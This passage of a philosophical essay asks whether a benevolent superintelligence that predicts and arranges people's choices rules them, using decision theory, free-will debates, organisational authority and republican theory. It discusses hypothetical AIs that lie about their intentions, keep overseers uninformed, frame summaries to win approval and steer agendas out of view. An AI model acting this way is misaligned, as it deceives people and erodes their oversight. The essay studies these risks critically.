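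The first voice finds this a little scary, since the person's welfare now seems to depend on how the AI reasons as well as on what it does. One reader of the essay suggested a less mysterious description, that the verdict depends on what the AI would have done if the person had worked more or less. Many ordinary facts also depend on what would have happened in other circumstances. For example, a thermostat set to 20 degrees and a heater on a fixed setting may keep two rooms equally warm all evening, but opening a window would cool only the room with the heater. We can see this difference without knowing how the thermostat works inside.

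Another reader added that the result should change in proportion to the change in effort, which makes the constraint a matter of degree. An AI that made up half of any shortfall below $1,000,000 would leave the person with $500,000 plus half their earnings, so each dollar earned would add fifty cents. It would have given our hard worker only $125.

Designers of welfare systems face the same choice. A benefit that tops people up to a guaranteed income falls by a dollar for each dollar they earn, while a flat payment to everybody stays the same. But claimants usually know the rules, whereas the person in the example apparently doesn't know about the AI. If they did, they might stop working, and the AI would have to forecast that and pay the full million. Yudkowsky sees a separate danger in help so reliable that people stop using their own strength. An AI might avoid this by lying about what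 it would do, but that would cheat anyone who shares Yudkowsky's wish to really steer their own life.

A reader raised a good objection to the second voice. The person's future still depends heavily on their choice, because one option leads to riches they earned themselves and the other to an idle life on a gift. The AI has fixed only how much money the person ends up with. Someone who cares only about money therefore has no say over what matters to them, but someone who wants a career still decides whether to have one. An AI that also had views about the person's career, marriage and hobbies would fix those too.

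How much a superintelligence determines therefore depends on how many things it has preferences about. The forum post *Is "Control" of a Superintelligence Possible?* (2022) describes a world in which a superintelligence predetermines every choice and people only feel in control. A commenter replied with two extremes. One AI cares whether someone sips their water at 10:04:22 or 10:04:25 and arranges their morning accordingly. The other has no preferences about the world beyond some narrow task. The post's bleak description fits the first AI, and the commenter doubted that even a superintelligence could achieve that much control within the laws of physics.

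### What to hold fixed

The second voice says it "one-boxes" on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor with an excellent record offers you two boxes. The open one holds $1,000. The closed one holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Some people take both, because the money is either there or not by the time they choose. One-boxers take only the closed box, because people who do that almost always find a million dollars in it.

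*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) defends a theory that recommends taking one box. The theory relies on what the paper calls subjunctive dependence. When the predictor works out your decision by going through the same reasoning as you, its forecast would have been different if that reasoning had led to a different decision. Philosophers dispute whether this is the right way to decide what to do. The claim about the $250 doesn't depend on who is right, because even people who take both boxes can agree that if the person had been lazier, the AI would have forecast lower earnings and paid out more.

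The dependence test, in which we suppose that the person had decided differently, can be read in two ways. On the *narrow* reading, the arrangement stays the same. On the *wide* reading, the AI keeps its aims and powers but may choose another arrangement because it foresees the different decision. The $250 gift passes the narrow test but fails the wide one for anyone earning less than a million.

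The weekend menus show how far apart the two readings can be. Suppose the AI wants someone to go fishing and shows them three activities out of ten. They may pick any of the three, so the narrow test is met. But the AI can get them to go fishing whenever it is among their top eight, by offering it with two activities they like less. If every ranking were equally likely, they would go fishing 80 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent with a random menu. If they would rather stay at home than do anything ranked below fifth, the figure falls to 50 percent. A rule against overriding people's decisions secures dependence only in the narrow sense, though a right to refuse restores some of the wider kind.

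The selection test also needs tightening. The AI with the flat gift meets the test as worded, because it foresaw a total of $1,999,750 and could have caused a different one by giving less, but the forecast played no part in its decision. It is like the manager who leaves the counter alone on principle. The AI that wanted exactly $1,999,750 is like James, who leaves the counter alone because he likes what he sees. The test should be whether the AI chose the arrangement for the sake of the outcome.

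With that change the two tests usually agree, because an agent that wants a particular result will normally adjust its methods to get it. They disagree when the agent has no other methods. Yudkowsky's second voice wouldn't mind a $250 gift from an AI that could give only $250. Such an AI would have chosen the gift for its result, but the person would have been poor if they had slacked off.

They also disagree when the agent's aim follows the person's wishes. Suppose a cook has worked for a family for years and never asks what they want, because he always knows. Every evening he picks a dinner, foreseeing that they will eat and enjoy it, and he could have picked others. But if their tastes had been different, he would have cooked something else. He selects every dinner, yet it seems wrong to say that he governs what they eat, at least as long as he keeps cooking to their tastes.

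So premise 4 is too strong. A more plausible version is that someone governs when they select outcomes by aims that wouldn't change if the people affected wanted something else. That covers the AI that wants you to have a million whether or not you care about money, and the AI that raises the vaccination rate to protect other people's babies. A benevolent AI could still act like the cook much of the time, but not always, because people's wishes conflict and because some people have no settled preference, like the pupil who takes carrots in one layout and fries in another.

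### Foreknowledge and the laws of physics

In *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, the forum writer Vladimir Nesov argues more generally that a superintelligence can know everything you will do without taking your decisions from you. Nesov sees this as the old puzzle of free will and determinism. People still decide what they do even though they obey the laws of physics in every detail. Nesov thinks that, in the same way, a superintelligence may foresee your actions, or even carry them out for you, and you can still have influence over them.

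An earlier post, *Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do* (2024), compares a person to the source code of a program. An optimizing compiler turns source code into machine instructions that may look very different and run much faster, but the meaning of the source still determines what the instructions do. On this view, a superintelligence with a superb model of you has a better way of finding out what you decide, but you are still the reason it gets that answer.

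Nesov imagines a superintelligence showing you a formal proof that you will go through the left-hand door. If you are someone who would respond by going right, it cannot show you a correct proof of this kind, so you control which proofs exist. One commenter partly agreed, but pointed out that the proof is only one of the things that affect you. A superintelligence that can also set the others may find a combination in which you read the proof and still go left. Another commenter thought it could search for a proof persuasive enough to come true when you read it. If it only wants you to go left, it also has little reason to show you a proof at all.

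Nesov seems to be right about foreknowledge alone. If a friend correctly predicts what you will order, writes it down and keeps the envelope sealed until after the meal, she hasn't affected your dinner. The comparison with physics fails when the predictor acts on the prediction. Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, give an example that shows why. Romeo will find a way round a wall that separates him from Juliet, but iron filings won't find a way round something that keeps them from a magnet.

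Physics is like the filings here. If you had chosen the right-hand door, you would have ended up on the right, and no law would have shifted to bring you back. (A determinist will say that either the past or the laws would then have been different, but neither would have been different in order to get you through the left-hand door.) The laws of physics don't involve comparing the values of *f*(*a*) across the set *A* of arrangements. Yudkowsky similarly says that people don't pray to gravity because they know it doesn't adapt to individuals, and he builds a proposal about stable rules on this point.

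Several commenters on the 2024 post pressed Nesov on this. One observed that someone who puts a kettle on a lit stove has boiled the water, even though they control none of the individual exchanges of heat inside it. Another said that if a superintelligence controls the context in which people decide, and never fails, then the immediate cause of an action is still inside the person but the ultimate cause isn't. The same commenter imagined a superintelligence finding someone a spouse by hacking a self-driving car to bump theirs when both passengers are looking for somebody new. The commenter was inclined to call this help, a more elaborate version of seating two friends together at dinner.

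Nesov replies that a superintelligence doesn't have to use its power in this way, since "non-coercion is also a possible aim" (*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*). Nesov also argues that a person under strong enough manipulation is no longer the one deciding, so what they say isn't their own decision. Nesov therefore needs an account of which decisions are really a person's own, and that account uses *hypothetical histories*.

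What a person would legitimately decide can be judged by what they decide across all the life stories they could have, under every possible set of influences. Although any one story depends on accidents, the whole collection depends only on the person. The standard leaves out stories in which someone rewrites the person's brain, and perhaps all those that contain a superintelligence or a brilliant swindler. In the remaining stories, the person may get better at thinking in mild ways, but the decisions are largely their own. Nesov concludes that a superintelligence can't make these decisions for them, because if it intervened much in the stories, the decisions would stop being theirs.

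An AI that aimed to meet this standard would resemble the cook. It might select a great deal, but if the person had been different, the stories and the result would have been different too. This is a serious answer to premise 4, and it shows that foresight and power don't by themselves make an AI a ruler.

Still, the account has trouble with Carolyn's cafeteria. Some of the legitimate histories put the carrots first and others put the fries first, so a pupil who takes whatever comes first decides differently depending on the history. Nesov recognizes this and suggests leaving such questions mostly to decisions the person makes inside the histories, in the hope that those decisions settle on something stable. They probably do for someone who has decided never to eat meat. When they don't, somebody has to choose how to combine the histories, and if the AI does, it is selecting again.

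The histories also leave out superintelligences, but many of the choices that matter would exist only because of one, such as whether to take a drug that adds a century to a person's life. The AI could write this offer into the story, but it would have to describe the drug, and the description would affect what the person chooses.

In the case of the marriage, the bump in the car didn't rewrite anybody's brain, and the couple may have thought about each other as carefully as any couple does. In Nesov's terms, they are both still whole. The theory is most informative about manipulation that destroys the person, but the argument about superintelligence is mostly about gentle arrangements that leave the person intact.

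### Molina's God and the puppets

Theologians have argued about a similar problem since the sixteenth century. The Spanish Jesuit Luis de Molina believed that God has complete providential control over history, and that people are free in the strong sense that neither earlier events nor laws of nature settle what they will choose. To hold both beliefs, he distinguished between kinds of divine knowledge.

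According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Middle Knowledge*, God's natural knowledge covers what is necessarily true, and his free knowledge covers what he himself intends to do. Middle knowledge covers what free creatures would do if they existed in various circumstances. It is contingent, like free knowledge, since it could have been true that Peter would stay loyal in the courtyard where he denied Christ, but God doesn't make it true. In *More on Molinism*, the philosopher John Martin Fischer explains that God has this knowledge before he decides anything, and that Molinists hold that determinism would rule out human freedom but divine foreknowledge doesn't.

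Molina's God knows *f*ᵢ(*a*), how person *i* would respond in circumstance *a*, for every possible person and circumstance. He then decides whom to create and where to put them, but he has no choice about how they would respond. Premise 3 describes a superintelligence in nearly the same terms. Molina's God meets the selection test more completely than any machine could, because he chooses everything except *f*.

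Critics reply that these people are puppets. *On Molinism and Manipulation* examines several arguments that compare Molina's God to a manipulator and conclude that human freedom is diminished. The comparison is natural enough. If a colleague knew exactly what you would do in every situation and arranged one to get you to resign, you would feel used, even if you resigned for good reasons.

A Molinist can answer that a puppet's movements start with the puppeteer, whereas Peter's denial starts with Peter. On this view, God also doesn't control what Peter would freely do in a given circumstance. If there were no circumstance in which Peter would freely stay loyal, God could not have a freely loyal Peter. The pupil who takes carrots wherever they are placed is protected in the same way.

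This protection may be weak, though. Suppose someone would refuse a bribe in 99 out of 100 situations and accept it in the other because of some trivial combination of weather, music and breakfast. A briber who picks the moment blindly has a 1 percent chance of success. If the briber can look through 300 such situations, each with an independent 1 percent chance, and knows how each would turn out, the chance of finding at least one that works is 95 percent. Some critics of Molina have similarly argued that if free choices could vary with irrelevant details, God could get almost anyone to do almost anything by adjusting those details.

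A superintelligence wouldn't have middle knowledge in Molina's sense, and some philosophers doubt that God could have it either. If nothing settles what Peter would do, it is hard to say what could make one answer true rather than another. An AI would have to forecast from causes, such as habits, brain chemistry and surroundings. It would have only probabilities where those causes leave a choice open, but would be closer to the goddess in the next example where they settle it.

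What interests me least in this debate is whether Molina was right about God; what matters for premise 4 is what his defenders concede.

 

Molinists believe that God governs the world through providence, and they use middle knowledge to explain how. They deny only that being governed in this way makes people unfree. So a Molinist could accept premise 4 and agree that a superintelligence with such foresight would govern everyone, yet hold that people remained free. But believers also think that God is perfectly good and entitled to rule, so this conclusion might be harder to live with if the ruler were a machine built by a company.

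### Diana and Ernie

The philosopher Alfred Mele removes the mystery about undetermined choices by supposing that the universe is deterministic, meaning that its past and its laws allow only one future. A goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the laws and the complete state of the universe, and she works out how to put together a zygote in a woman called Mary that will grow into a man, Ernie, who will do the act that brings the event about. Thirty years later Ernie, who is sane, well informed and self-controlled, thinks it over, judges the act best and does it.

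Fischer, in *The Zygote Argument remixed*, quotes the argument that Mele builds on this:

1. Because of how Diana made his zygote, Ernie isn't free or morally responsible for anything.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility go, there is no significant difference between his origin and that of any ordinary person in a deterministic universe.
3. So determinism rules out freedom and responsibility.

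Incompatibilists accept all three steps. Compatibilists, who think people can be free in a deterministic universe, have to reject one of the first two. Mele is undecided about the first.

Fischer rejects it by starting with an accidental conception. John and Mary conceive Ernie despite using contraception. If Ernie is responsible for what he does at thirty, his responsibility can hardly depend on his parents not having planned him. He would be just as responsible if they had planned him, or even if they had chosen the moment in the belief that their son would then perform this very act. Fischer then puts Diana in the parents' place and sees no reason to judge Ernie differently. In a second version, a robot with no mental states implants the zygote when a random-number generator shows a 1. Fischer can't see what difference it would make if Diana implanted it instead.

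He calls the result a dialectical stalemate. People who begin with Diana conclude that ordinary determined people aren't responsible, while people who begin with John and Mary conclude that Ernie is responsible. Nesov and the commenters are in a similar position. Nesov starts from physics, which doesn't interfere with our decisions, and applies the same conclusion to superintelligence. The commenters start from a superintelligence that arranges what you decide.

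The stalemate is about responsibility, but premise 4 is about governing, and there the cases do differ. Diana picked Ernie's act, whereas the robot didn't pick anything. She would have made a different zygote if Ernie had been going to do something else, so his act fails the wide dependence test. Nothing similar is true of the accidental conception. A compatibilist can therefore say that Ernie is fully responsible and also that Diana decided what he would do. Fischer has suggested something close to this in later work. De Marco and Cyr's *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* reports his view that our unease about such cases is a response to the victim's lost autonomy, which responsibility doesn't require.

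If the incompatibilist reply is right and the universe is deterministic, nobody has ever been free in the relevant sense, so a superintelligence can't take that freedom away. If the universe isn't deterministic, people may be free now, but a little chance in their choices wouldn't protect them from manipulation. De Marco and Cyr describe Paru, a gentle woman whose values a team of manipulators replaces overnight with a killer's. Chance still leaves it open whether she will kill one neighbour, kill his twin or faint. She kills the first neighbour, and many people judge that she isn't responsible, although she could have done otherwise.

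Other compatibilists accept that Ernie isn't responsible, or is less so, but reject the second step because they think Diana makes the difference. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) reviews their proposals, two of which come very close to the wide dependence test. Gideon Yaffe compares two people who grow up shut in a dark room and become docile. One was shut in by a jailer who wants no trouble for the monarch, the other by misfortune. If the jailer's prisoner began to turn rebellious, the jailer would correct him, but no one would correct the other. So Yaffe says that "fewer lives are available" to the prisoner.

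Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias take the source of an action to be whatever it depends on most reliably. Suppose that just after Ernie decided to act, his sister had texted him that she had landed on Mars, and he had been so proud that he forgot to act. His decision would then have failed to produce the act. But Diana, who designed him, would have foreseen the text and designed him differently so that he still acted. The act depends more reliably on her decision than on his, so Deery and Nahmias conclude that she is its source.

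These proposals face counterexamples as theories of responsibility. In a case from Harry Frankfurt, a neuroscientist monitors Frank's brain, ready to step in if he is about to make the wrong choice, but Frank makes the right one on his own. He had no other life available, yet most people hold him responsible. De Marco and Cyr add a counterexample in the opposite direction. Psychologists give Sally, a sweet-natured woman, a killer's values so that she will murder George, but they make a mistake and she murders Henry instead. Nobody selected Henry's death, yet Sally seems no more to blame for it than she would have been for George's.

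These counterexamples are weaker against a claim about governing. The neuroscientist did control which choice Frank would make, even though Frank made it himself, and the psychologists didn't control whom Sally killed. An AI might likewise decide what people do while leaving them responsible for it, or damage someone's judgement so badly that they aren't responsible, without deciding what they do. The debate about free will therefore can't settle premise 4 by itself.

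Ordinary people's judgements fit this account fairly well. Murray and Lombrozo ran seven online experiments with 480 participants each, using stories in which one event leads to another and someone dies. In one, a tourist at the top of a skyscraper drops a nut into a businessman's coffee. The businessman leaps up, knocks over the table and kills a man called Cedric. Participants rated the businessman's responsibility on a scale from 1 to 7. The rating did not change significantly when the tourist had merely foreseen the leap, but it fell from 4.93 to 4.53 when he intended it. The rating was 4.87 when both men intended Cedric's death and 5.44 when the tourist had only wanted to fluster the businessman.

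The large drop in the rating, from 5.42 to 3.63, came when the tourist used a drug that made the businessman want to kill. Murray and Lombrozo call this bypassing, because the drug goes around the person's deliberation. Menus, defaults and true information don't bypass deliberation in that way, so people would probably hold a chooser largely responsible even when an AI had arranged the choice. But this is only evidence about whom people would blame, because participants weren't asked who was in charge.

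In *Manipulation and Moral Standing*, Patrick Todd imagines a God who creates a deterministic universe knowing that a man named Ernie will kill someone for selfish reasons, and who then blames Ernie for it. Even readers who blame Ernie may feel that this God is in no position to. Todd takes this as evidence that Ernie isn't blameworthy at all, while critics answer that God is too involved in the killing to blame him for it. On either explanation, a superintelligence that had arranged someone's choice to get a particular result couldn't clear itself by pointing out that the choice was theirs.

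## Formal deference and real authority

Ernie may be fully responsible for an act that Diana selected. If so, a superintelligence could govern people who make all their own decisions and deserve the credit and blame for them. Formal deference also gives those people the right to decide, but in many organisations the person with that right doesn't really make the decisions.

### The superior who signs

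Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. They point out that shareholders have limited control over a board of directors. Top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve whatever the divisions send up.

In their model, a superior and a subordinate can carry out one project or none. All the projects look alike at first, and at least one would be very bad for the superior and at least one for the subordinate. Each can put effort into finding out what the projects are worth. If the superior finds out, she picks the one she likes best, whatever the subordinate recommends. If only he finds out, he recommends his own favourite. She could refuse it, but she approves because it benefits her on average, while choosing for herself without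 information could be disastrous. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

Suppose the person with formal authority learns what the options would do with probability *E*, and her subordinate learns with probability *e*. The subordinate gets his way when only he knows, which happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. A superintelligence would nearly always know what its proposals would do, so *e* would be close to 1. A person who understood one proposal in twenty would then make one decision in twenty, and the AI would make the other nineteen without overriding anyone.

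We can also use the model to calculate how much the superior gains from the right to overrule her subordinate. Let *B* be the value to her of her favourite project, and *α* the average fraction of *B* that she gets from his. Leaving aside the cost of effort, she expects *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* if she can overrule him and *eαB* + (1 − *e*)*EB* if she can't. The difference is *Ee*(1 − *α*)*B*, so the right matters only when both know the facts and disagree. If *E* is 5 percent, *e* is 1 and *α* is 0.9, she gets 90.5 percent of *B* with the right and 90 percent without it.

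People could try to understand more of the proposals, but a good adviser gives them little reason to. In the model, the value to the superior of raising her chance of being informed is (1 − *αe*)*B* per unit of probability. If her subordinate is informed half the time and his favourite project is worth half as much to her as her own, this value is 0.75*B*. For the superintelligence described above, it is 0.1*B*. Both the AI's knowledge and its good will make checking less worthwhile. People may also have too little time to check. Aghion and Tirole mention that outside members of a thesis jury who wait until the thesis arrives usually have to accept it. People ruling on the proposals of a much faster machine would often be in the same position.

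The subordinate may prefer not to share what he knows, even though it would make the superior's search easier. If she learns enough to pick her own favourite, he gets only a fraction *β* of what his own favourite would have brought him. In the model he gains from helping her only if *β* is greater than *e*, which is impossible when *e* is 1. A subordinate whom nobody can overrule never loses by informing her. A rule of deference could therefore give an AI with firm views about what is good for people a motive to keep them uninformed, which it wouldn't have if nobody could overrule it. The subordinate in the model wants perks and a career, but the algebra is the same if he wants to protect other people's babies. The motive disappears only if *β* is 1, so that the AI is just as happy with whatever an informed person would pick.

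The last word also lets the superior get information from the subordinate. Suppose one project would harm her and he can prove which one. She can refuse to approve anything until he does, even though she has found out nothing herself. This works only with what Aghion and Tirole call hard information, which she can check immediately and without effort. If she can't check it, what he tells her is only a suggestion.

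### What never comes up

The superior in this model at least knows that there is a decision to make. In *Who Governs?* (1961), the political scientist Robert Dahl studied contested decisions in New Haven, Connecticut, and concluded that no elite ran the city, because different groups won on different issues. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz answered a year later that people also exercise power by keeping matters from reaching a decision. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), they called this "nondecision-making", the practice of limiting decisions to safe issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures.

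A superintelligence could respect every vote of a town council and still decide what the council votes on. If it notices 10,000 matters a week that the council might reasonably consider, and the council has time for ten, it has to leave out 99.9 percent of them. Leaving them out becomes nondecision-making only if it serves some purpose, such as steering the council away from the question of the AI's own role. Being able to add items themselves gives councillors a check on this power, but only for items that occur to them.

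Bachrach and Baratz hold that people under someone's power still choose. A man who hands over his wallet to save his life has made a decision under the robber's power, but if the robber has to kill him to get it, the robber has used force instead. So the fact that people make all their own decisions doesn't show that nobody has power over them.

On the other hand, their idea of power requires a conflict and a threat. Suppose a sentry tells a man to halt or be shot, and the man halts. If the man is a trained soldier who believes in obeying sentries, the gun made no difference and the sentry has exercised no power. Similarly, a president who sends Congress only bills it will like does not have power over it just because it passes them all. A benevolent superintelligence threatens nobody and can propose only what people will accept, so by this standard it would have influence but not power.

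The comparison with the president is weaker than it looks, because the agenda setter who got a budget of 9 from a voter who wanted 5 also proposed only what the voter would accept. The more bills Congress would have passed, the less we learn from its agreement to one of them, and people who would be badly off if they refused will accept almost anything.

The social theorist Steven Lukes denied that power requires a conflict. Social Theory Applied's *Social Theory and the Problem of Power* (2013) quotes him asking whether the supreme exercise of power isn't "to get others to have the desires you want them to have". On this view the soldier at the gate shows power at its most effective, because the army has taught him to want to obey. But people who agree freely and people trained to agree will say the same things. Slaves and serfs who seemed content in public often voiced their dissent where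 their masters couldn't hear them, so it was possible to find out that they had never really consented. People who talked everything over with a superintelligence would have fewer places to voice dissent unheard.

### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

*Superintelligence 15*, a set of notes for a reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarises several roles that Bostrom thinks a superintelligence might have. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own to pursue goals that may be long-range. Formal deference seems easiest with an oracle, because a town that asks one about a dam is still free to build the dam or not.

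But the oracle has to compose an answer. The notes reprint Yudkowsky's argument that even a system that only answers questions must choose each answer from all possible responses, and needs goals to do so. The question "What will happen if we build the dam?" has millions of true answers. The oracle can begin with the valley that will disappear or with the flood that the dam will prevent in twelve years, and it has to leave out nearly everything else. A blog summary of Bostrom's chapter, *Superintelligence* (2020), describes an oracle that handles open-ended questions by ranking the possible truthful answers, but the oracle would still need a standard to rank them by.

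How much room this leaves depends on the question. Bostrom counts a pocket calculator as a narrow superintelligent oracle, but nobody thinks calculators govern the accountants who use them, because a sum has only one right answer. The person who consults an oracle also sets the agenda, which the town council above could not fully do. People give up that advantage when they ask the oracle which questions they should ask, and they would be foolish not to ask if it knows so much more than they do.

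A genie has to interpret commands. If the townspeople tell it to stop the river flooding the streets, it can build a dam, restore the wetlands upstream or move the lowest houses uphill. Ideally it would follow what they meant and not just their exact words, but they may not have had a particular method in mind.

The genie could describe its plan first and wait for approval. According to the reading-group notes, such a preview probably wouldn't help much. The future is too complicated to fit in a human brain or a short conversation, so the genie has to summarise, and people will notice a subtle fault only if the genie points it out. The preview helps when the genie is unsure whether a particular feature would bother people. If it is wrong about their values and doesn't know how, it won't know what to point out. A genie that understood people perfectly would avoid this mistake, but it would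 also know which summary would win their approval. It could foresee whether they would approve the plan under each available description, just as it could foresee their other choices.

A sovereign sets the conditions in which people make their other decisions. Suppose one manages a region's water, transport and rents under strict orders never to override anyone's decision about where to live. It obeys, but it also plans the bus routes and new housing that people consider when choosing a home, so it influences nearly everything they base that choice on.

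An AI's role alone doesn't show how much it controls. According to the notes, an AI that worked in an office on its own initiative and had no wider ambitions would count as a sovereign. An oracle that everyone consulted about marriage, work and politics would affect far more. Bachrach and Baratz offer a more useful way to measure power, by which matters it covers, how strongly it affects them and how many people it reaches. A traffic policeman, for example, has power over citizens only in their role as motorists.

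### The kindly master

So far the question has been who controls the result, but republican philosophers (named for the Roman Republic, not a modern party) ask who could control it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates their view with a group of slaves whose master has the right to treat them more or less as he pleases, but is well-meaning and mostly leaves them alone. If freedom is the absence of interference, these slaves have a good deal of it, a conclusion republicans reject.

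Philip Pettit, the leading modern writer in this tradition, holds in *Domination and Subordination* (2026) that freedom requires a secure legal position that doesn't depend on what others wish, and that a slave lacks this position however much latitude the master allows. He told *Persuasion* that the Romans considered anyone with a boss unfree. A master's control can be indirect. According to another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, masters usually have almost complete control over how their slaves act or over the conditions in which they act.

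*The Solved World*, an essay on benevolent superintelligence, argues that if an AI lets people's decisions stand only because it thinks it should, they decide only with its permission. Such formal deference still looks a lot like latitude. The essay grants that the system would mean well and might cure most diseases, but objects that people would have no standing to contest its decisions. It also rejects the usual compromise, in which the AI runs medicine and logistics and leaves relationships, art and politics alone. It calls the parts of life left alone "enclosures" because the AI would be the one to choose them.

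Constitutions also mark off protected areas, such as religion, and people don't usually feel enclosed by them. But the people a constitution protects can redraw those boundaries. If an AI left an area alone but only the AI could redraw its boundaries, that area would be an enclosure.

The republican complaint differs from premise 4 because an AI can dominate people without governing them. The cook from the earlier example doesn't govern the family's dinners, because he would have cooked something else if their tastes had been different. But if the family couldn't dismiss him and had no other kitchen, a republican would say that he dominated them, however good the food was. The complaint also applies to an AI that never interferes, as long as it could do so at will.

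A common objection is that this asks too much, because any three of your neighbours could overpower you if they joined forces. Republicans can answer that your neighbours would face the police, whereas the master can act with impunity. A superintelligence might be beyond the reach of any police force. The protection would then have to come from its design, for instance if its makers built it so that it could not override people even if it wanted to. That limit would be more like a law than like a master's good mood. But whoever could change the design, perhaps a company, would then be in the master's place.

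In his paper, Pettit replies to the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who says he drew inspiration from the republican approach but challenges its view that freedom from domination should guide the state.

### Power on a lead

Governments that nudge face the same accusation as the kindly master, and Schmidt (2017) defends them against it in *The Power to Nudge*. Schmidt says that one agent has *alien control* over another person if it can influence that person's life in a way the person does not control. A nudge can raise this worry even if people can refuse it and it gives them what they want, because someone else's will may still be directing them. Schmidt argues that a nudge involves no alien control if the people being nudged control the power to nudge.

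An example of Pettit's shows how someone can be interfered with and still be in control. A man who wants to eat less sugar gives his partner the key to his candy cabinet and keeps the right to have it back on 24 hours' notice. The partner then stops him eating candy, but only on his terms. Control needn't be active. A rider who lets a horse go where it likes is still in control if she could turn it whenever she wanted to. People could likewise leave most things to an AI without being under its rule, provided it would change course whenever they wanted. Consenting once is not enough, because someone can consent to a power and then lose all control over it.

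For whole populations, control is mostly indirect. Schmidt, following Pettit, wants elections, courts, independent regulators and specialist groups that monitor the government on consumer affairs, health or women's rights. People can only control what they can find out about. Critics reply that nobody can spot every nudge, so Schmidt asks only that a watchful person be able, with reasonable effort, to detect a nudge and understand its purpose. Most drivers know little about the safety rules that shaped their cars, and few shoppers could explain how European farm policy affects vegetable prices, yet we don't usually conclude that such rules escape democratic control. A cafeteria's decision to serve healthy food first seems easier to understand than either.

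Schmidt even thinks that controlled nudging can reduce alien control overall, because companies already nudge people constantly, rarely explain why and answer mainly to their shareholders. A superintelligence that accepted public control might likewise reduce alien control by counteracting the shops and advertisers that steer people now. If it answered only to its owners, it would instead nudge people without public control, and on a larger scale than any company.

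Another reply to the charge of domination is that influence counts as rule only when somebody is imposing a will. Critics of nudging rely on a similar idea when they object to planned influence but not to the influence of the weather. By this standard, an AI that ignored its forecasts on principle, or followed people's wishes whatever the result, would not be imposing a will.

But an agent can impose its will without any wish to dominate. A parent who sets a child's bedtime usually has no such wish but still imposes a decision on the child. A benevolent superintelligence with views about public health would sometimes be in the same position, and then it could rebut the charge of domination only by letting people control it.

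### The revision test

The exchange between Schmidt and the critics clarifies each part of the revision test. People can *inspect* an arrangement if a watchful person could find out that it exists, how it works and what it is for. They can *contest* it if they, or someone acting for them, can take an objection to somebody other than the architect. They can *change* it if a successful objection alters it even when the architect thinks the change is a mistake.

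Suppose an AI plans a city's bus routes and publishes its reasons. A passengers' association complains that nurses coming off the late shift can't get home. The council orders a night bus, although the AI forecasts that it will be nearly empty, and the bus starts running the next week. Here the council has real authority. It would not if the AI itself ruled on complaints, or if the city could reject a route only by giving up the AI altogether, including the planning it does for hospitals. In the second case, the council might accept a bad route to keep the AI, just as voters might approve a bad budget to keep their school open.

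The test allows someone to plan the buses, and it doesn't require passengers to understand the plan in detail. It can also work when nobody objects. An AI that knows the council will strike down a certain route has a reason not to propose it, just as the president has a reason not to send Congress a bill that it won't pass. Better forecasts even help here, because they let the AI avoid proposing what people would reject.

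Like the dependence test, though, it has a narrow and a wide reading. The narrow reading requires only that the routes change if people object to them. The wide reading also requires that the AI not choose the routes, or how it presents them, to affect whether people object. An AI could satisfy the narrow reading by obeying every order of the council, but fail the wide one by arranging things so that the council never gives orders the AI dislikes.

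### Contesting an architect that also explains

People often challenge experts whose explanations they depend on. A patient who doubts a surgeon can ask another surgeon, and a passenger can tell that a bus never came without knowing how buses are scheduled. Schmidt's comparison with car safety works because some engineers outside the regulator know about as much as those inside it, and they can tell a consumer group when something is wrong. Nobody would know as much as a superintelligence unless there were another one.

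The watchful person would also find it harder to recognise a superintelligence's nudges. Schmidt expects people to recognise a particular nudge because they know about nudges of that type, as the customer in Carolyn's cafeteria recognised her layout from a magazine. A superintelligence might use kinds of influence that no one has written about. It might also arrange things differently for each person, so customers couldn't compare what they saw. Schmidt thinks personalised nudges can increase people's control, because they may be able to choose which default applies to them. But they would have to know what the other defaults were and what each would do.

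Some of what a superintelligence told people would be hard information in Aghion and Tirole's sense, or close to it. An engineer who could not have designed the dam may still be able to verify that it will hold. People can safely depend on the AI for explanations like this. The reasons for choosing one arrangement over another are much harder to check, because they include claims about what people would have done under arrangements that nobody tried. The association can ask why the AI left out a particular route only if someone thinks of that route.

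Suppose the association asks the AI whether its complaint about the nurses is a good one. The AI truthfully answers that a night bus would take money from a clinic, and the association drops the complaint. If the AI would have found an equally true point for the night bus had it favored one, then it selected this decision too, because its explanation framed the choice. This holds even though people inspected the routes, contested them and made up their own minds.

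The revision test therefore has to cover explanations as well as routes. People need a way, outside the architect's control, to learn about an arrangement, or their right to change it may amount to no more than the superior's signature. Even without independent information, the nurses would still know whether they could get home at night, and a right to change the routes on that ground alone would be worth having.

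## Choices that change the person who chooses

The nurses who want a night bus can judge the AI's routes even if every explanation of those routes comes from the AI, because they know they want to get home. The example of the family cook, who doesn't govern what the family eats as long as he follows their tastes, also relies on people having wants of their own. But a family that eats one man's cooking for twenty years gets many of its tastes from him. If he foresees this, he can choose which tastes they develop while still cooking what they like every evening.

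So far *f*(*a*) has stood for what a person would choose under arrangement *a*. An arrangement can also affect what the person will want next year, and an AI that predicts this effect is choosing among future versions of the person when it picks an arrangement.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem formally. Researchers usually describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process, which consists of the states the world can be in, the actions open to the AI, the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. The AI looks for the policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) with the highest expected total reward. If the AI is serving a person, the reward function represents what that person wants, and it never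 changes. The paper replaces it with a family of reward functions, one for each state of mind the person could be in, and lets the AI's actions change the person's state of mind.

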